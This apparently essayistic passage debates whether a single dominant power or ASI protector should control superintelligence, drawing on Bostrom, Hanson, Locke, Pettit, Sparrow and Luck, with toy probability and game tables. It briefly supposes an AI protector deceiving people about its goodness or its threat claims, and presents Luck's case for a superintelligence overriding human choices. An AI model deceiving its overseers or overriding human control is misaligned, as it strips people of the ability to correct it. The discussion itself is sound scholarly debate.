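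The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known account of the danger in *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019). He suggests that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world first left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop people from doing highly illegal things, states cannot reliably cooperate even on the gravest problems, and there are so many people with such different motives that a few would use a terrible weapon if they had one.

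Bostrom imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering how to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might have banned nuclear research, or tried to get rid of all the glass, metal or batteries. If they had failed, wars might have gone on until nobody could build a bomb from the ruins. In reality, a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. That was luck, and the next powerful weapon might be much easier to build.

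Suppose a million people could make such a weapon, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year. The chance of at least one attack in a year would be about 63 per cent. If only ten governments could make it, and each was a thousand times more likely than one of those people to use it, the chance would be about 1 per cent.

Defenders of concentrated control add that the spread of AI would be very hard to reverse. Once a developer publishes a powerful model, anyone can copy it and no government can recall it. Training also gets cheaper. If better algorithms cut the computation it needs by two-thirds each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $17,000 in ten years, even without cheaper chips. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary offices and garages instead of a few huge data centres. These defenders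 conclude that whoever reaches ASI first should stop others from building it while there are still few places to watch.

They also expect people to live well under such a power even if it is only a little kind. If AI made the world a thousand times richer, a ruler who kept 99 per cent of everything and shared out the rest would leave other people with ten times today's total income between them.

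### Whether attackers would outpace defenders

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. Eighty years after the first nuclear explosion, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Defenders also gain from new technology. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, laboratories with better AI and far more money could use it to design a vaccine. Police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. A weapon that could threaten the whole world today might be fairly easy to stop by the time a small group could afford it.

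Defenders of concentrated control reply that protection has to work against every new kind of weapon that AI makes cheap. If there are ten, and the world has an independent 90 per cent chance of being able to defend itself against each, its chance of being able to defend itself against all of them is only about 35 per cent. Some defences also take a long time to put in place. A vaccine, for example, has to reach billions of people, and an attacker could release two viruses at once. Biologists worry about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, because immune systems might not recognise them.

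Nobody knows the real probabilities. Rendall and colleagues note that several writers want developers to concentrate on AI that helps defenders more than attackers, but researchers don't yet know how far this could shift the balance towards defence. Even a defence that stopped 99 per cent of attempts might not be enough. With an average of one attempt a year, the chance of at least one success in fifty years would be about 39 per cent.

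The danger is therefore serious but unproven, and Bostrom's conclusion allows for this. In a passage quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, he writes that his reflections give a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that other considerations could outweigh. He thinks the strength of this reason roughly matches the probability that the hypothesis is true.

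Some of the danger may also be temporary. If laboratories need two years to prepare for a new kind of virus, governments could block public access for two years to models that can design it. That would require some central control, but much less than permanent rule by whoever built the models first.

### Whether several powers could do the same work

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they were rivals and neither had conquered the other. Some defenders of concentrated control expect the American and Chinese governments to cooperate in a similar way to prevent everyone else from building dangerous AI systems. This would still concentrate a great deal of power, but in two protectors instead of one.

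Other proposals would give the job to an institution that many states control. Rendall and colleagues compare these proposals to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946, which would have put the most dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. An AI authority could fail for similar reasons. States would have to accept very close inspection, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop ASI on widely available hardware. The middle-power treaty against superintelligence would face this problem too.

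An agreement between rival governments could stop states from defecting, but each government would still have to watch its private citizens to catch anyone using cheap hardware to build a weapon at home. A single protector would have to do the same, so cheap hardware is not in itself a reason to prefer one protector to several. The best argument for a single protector is that rival governments might hide their own projects from each other's inspectors.

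The choice between one power and several depends mostly on whether good powers could restrain a bad one. Suppose each power has an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming murderous. With three powers, the chance that at least one does is about 27 per cent, so if any one of them could destroy the world, three powers are much worse than one. But if two decent powers could restrain the third, disaster would require at least two to become murderous, and the chance of that is about 3 per cent.

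Defenders of accepting a dominant protector assume that a single murderous power would be enough to cause a catastrophe, at least once AI can invent new weapons quickly. That seems more plausible if the power releases a virus than if it invades. A power that wanted to rule the world rather than destroy it would also have reason to fear retaliation.

Establishing a monopoly could be as dangerous as not having one. The analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead, use part of it to make ASI safe, and then oversee an international safety system from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan seems to assume China would not attack first, and that Washington would then treat safety as an important goal. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

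### Who would restrain the protector

The English philosopher John Locke answered a much older version of this argument in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Defenders of absolute monarchy said it kept subjects from harming one another. In section 93, Locke agreed that a monarch's subjects had laws and judges to settle their quarrels, but pointed out that they had nobody to appeal to against the monarch. In his view, people who accepted such a ruler took care to avoid polecats and foxes but thought it safe to be "devoured by lions".

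He also says the monarch protects his subjects because he profits from their labour, just as an owner stops his working animals from hurting each other. If AI did all the work, a protector might not have even that reason to look after its clients.

Defenders of accepting a dominant protector can reply that the thieves and murderers Locke had in mind could not kill everyone. If a private citizen could start a plague that killed billions, submitting to an absolute ruler for protection might be sensible. Locke's objection still matters, because people deciding whether to submit must also weigh the chance that the protector will be cruel.

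Suppose a free world that avoids disaster is worth 100 and a destroyed world is worth nothing. Life under a decent protector is worth 70, because people are safe but not free. Life under a cruel one is worth −200, because its victims would prefer not to be alive. Assume any protector would prevent the disaster. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the protector is cruel, accepting it is worth about 67, so people should accept it only if the chance of disaster without it is above 33 per cent. If the chance of cruelty is 10 per cent, accepting is worth 43, and the chance of disaster has to be above 57 per cent.

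Some defenders give that same range, 1 to 10 per cent, for the chance that the person who ends up controlling ASI would be truly terrible.

### Whether secure rulers would become kinder

The defenders who give that estimate also expect most rulers to improve once nobody could threaten them. On this view, past rulers were often cruel because they were afraid, greedy or badly informed. A king who might be tortured to death if he lost his throne had a strong reason to crush possible rivals, but a ruler protected by ASI would have no such reason. He also wouldn't need to seize anyone's land or labour to become richer, and he could discuss his mistakes over centuries with an honest adviser far more intelligent than any minister.

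Ignorance did cause some terrible suffering. In 1959, the Communist Party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple its meat deliveries in a year. To meet the target, he had dairy cows and breeding animals slaughtered, which crippled later production. He killed himself in 1960. A competent and honest AI adviser would probably have warned his superiors that the promise was impossible to keep.

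A ruler would choose what kind of AI adviser to have. If he disliked criticism, he could ask for one that agreed with him, and nobody could make him change it. Comfort might also leave him with little reason to examine his values. A three-year-old who got everything he asked for would probably not grow into a wise adult, and an adult with unlimited power might spend centuries on entertainment.

Leopold II of Belgium is a useful comparison because he ruled two peoples at once. In Belgium, where a parliament limited his power, he was an ordinary constitutional monarch. In the Congo, which he owned personally until 1908, his agents used murder and mutilation to make people collect rubber. Defenders of accepting a dominant protector blame his greed, which a ruler with ASI would have much less reason to feel. Greed was clearly part of the cause, but he was far less dangerous to the Belgians, who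 could restrain him.

No ruler in history has been as secure as this argument requires, so there is no direct evidence for or against it. That is a good reason not to rely on it, because if secure rulers did not improve, their subjects would find out too late to remove them.

A kind ruler could also make bad values permanent. If someone with ASI had taken control of the world in 1700, slavery might have lasted far longer, even if he had believed he was a good man. The defenders doubt that a secure ruler would lock in his values, because he would lose the freedom to change his mind. But a ruler might accept that loss if he feared what his successors could do.

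Sparrow (2023) warns in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that making an AI system's motives permanent would increase the risk that its view of people's interests would drift away from their own view. An AI protector that nobody could retrain, like the one in Davidson's plan, would carry the same risk.

### Freedom under a kind master

Even a protector that was never cruel would have its clients at its mercy. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that this alone makes people unfree. He defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in certain choices that another person can make, where interference is arbitrary if the people it affects cannot control it. Similarly, a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

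Not every government is a master by this test. A democratic government interferes in its citizens' lives by taxing them, but they can challenge its decisions in public and in court, and vote it out of office. If that fails, they may be able to overthrow it. Sparrow applies the test to a friendly superintelligence and concludes that people would be its pets. It might ask them what they wanted and do exactly that, but they could not stop it if it changed its mind.

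Sparrow also thinks such a life would change how people behave. Citizens of a free country can look each other in the eye, which Pettit treats as a sign that neither dominates the other. Pets work to please their owners, and people might do the same with a superintelligence in case it turned against them. They would also find it hard to make long-term plans without knowing how it would react. Allied governments have a mild version of this problem when they try to guess what Washington wants before it releases a model.

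In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that anyone who accepted Sparrow's argument would also have to hope that God does not exist. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and people could neither overthrow God nor meet God as an equal. God's goodness would not change this, because Sparrow says that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Yet many people who value freedom also want God to exist. Luck infers that these people should not want to be as free as possible.

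Luck compares two imaginary futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence makes humanity rich and decadent, and people decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future, the system cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or enslave intelligent life everywhere. In the other, the system can act against those interests, and it stops the attacks. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although its people are less free. He says we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while still allowing someone to interfere when it is right to do so.

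Luck takes a more familiar example from the philosopher Anca Gheaus. Parents dominate their children, and Gheaus argues that removing this power altogether would deprive children of the care and closeness they need. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes acceptable, not that adults are like children. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* makes the related point that losing the freedom to behave badly is not always bad. It suggests that morally better machines might stop people from discriminating in favour of their own tribes.

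Luck's argument counters the claim that all domination is bad, but it does much less to support accepting any particular protector. The God in his comparison is perfectly good by definition, but people would have to find out whether an AI system was good, and a bad one would have a strong reason to deceive them. Parents are also a poor model for permanent rule, because courts can take children away from cruel parents and most children grow up and leave home. *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* (Koutsakis and Giannakaki, 2024) argues that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how a superintelligent AI works, and even more so if they don't.

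Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master. He claims only that if building one would be bad, loss of freedom would not be the reason, provided that the system interfered only when it should.

Pettit's view does not settle whether to accept a dominant protector either. A person drowning at sea would reasonably board a ship even if its captain had absolute power over the passengers. Pettit's view gives that person a reason to count the loss of freedom, even if the captain is kind, and to want the voyage to end, but submission to a dominant AI power might be permanent.

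### A good choice for one country and a bad one for all

Each country can be right to submit to a protector, given what the others will do, even if a world in which every country submits is worse than one in which none does. People sometimes overlook this when they argue that a protector must be good for countries because one after another chooses it.

Suppose five countries each have a well-being of 60 when none has submitted. A country that submits gains 20 in security, but its chips and money make the protector more dangerous, which lowers every country's well-being by 8, including its own. It therefore gains 12 by submitting, whatever the others do. If all five submit, each gains 20 and loses 40, so its well-being falls from 60 to 40.

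In the cascade model, a country's best choice depended on how many others had joined. These five countries would each submit even if they were sure that nobody else would, so reassuring one another would not help. They would need an agreement that penalized any country by more than 12 for submitting.

Defenders of a dominant protector can use the same example to support their side. Suppose each country that submits loses freedom it values at 20, but its submission helps the protector catch people who are building terrible weapons, which benefits every country by 8. Each country would then do better to stay out and rely on the others to submit, although all five would be better off if they all submitted.

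| | If submission makes the protector more dangerous | If submission helps prevent mass destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody submits | 60 each | 60 each |
| One country submits | 72 for it, 52 for each of the others | 48 for it, 68 for each of the others |
| All five submit | 40 each | 80 each |

In the right-hand column, five sensible refusals lead to a bad result, which the defenders would say justifies forcing countries to join. But a protector would have an incentive to claim that the right-hand column was true even if it knew that the left-hand one was. Clients would therefore need evidence from sources the protector did not control about the weapons it said it was preventing and how it was using its power.

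A government cannot tell from its own incentives which column it is in. It might submit because the protector is the world's best defence against a plague, or because its neighbours have already made the protector too strong to refuse. In the second case, its ministers could sign the agreement, rightly believing they had no better choice, and still wish that none of the five countries had been able to sign.
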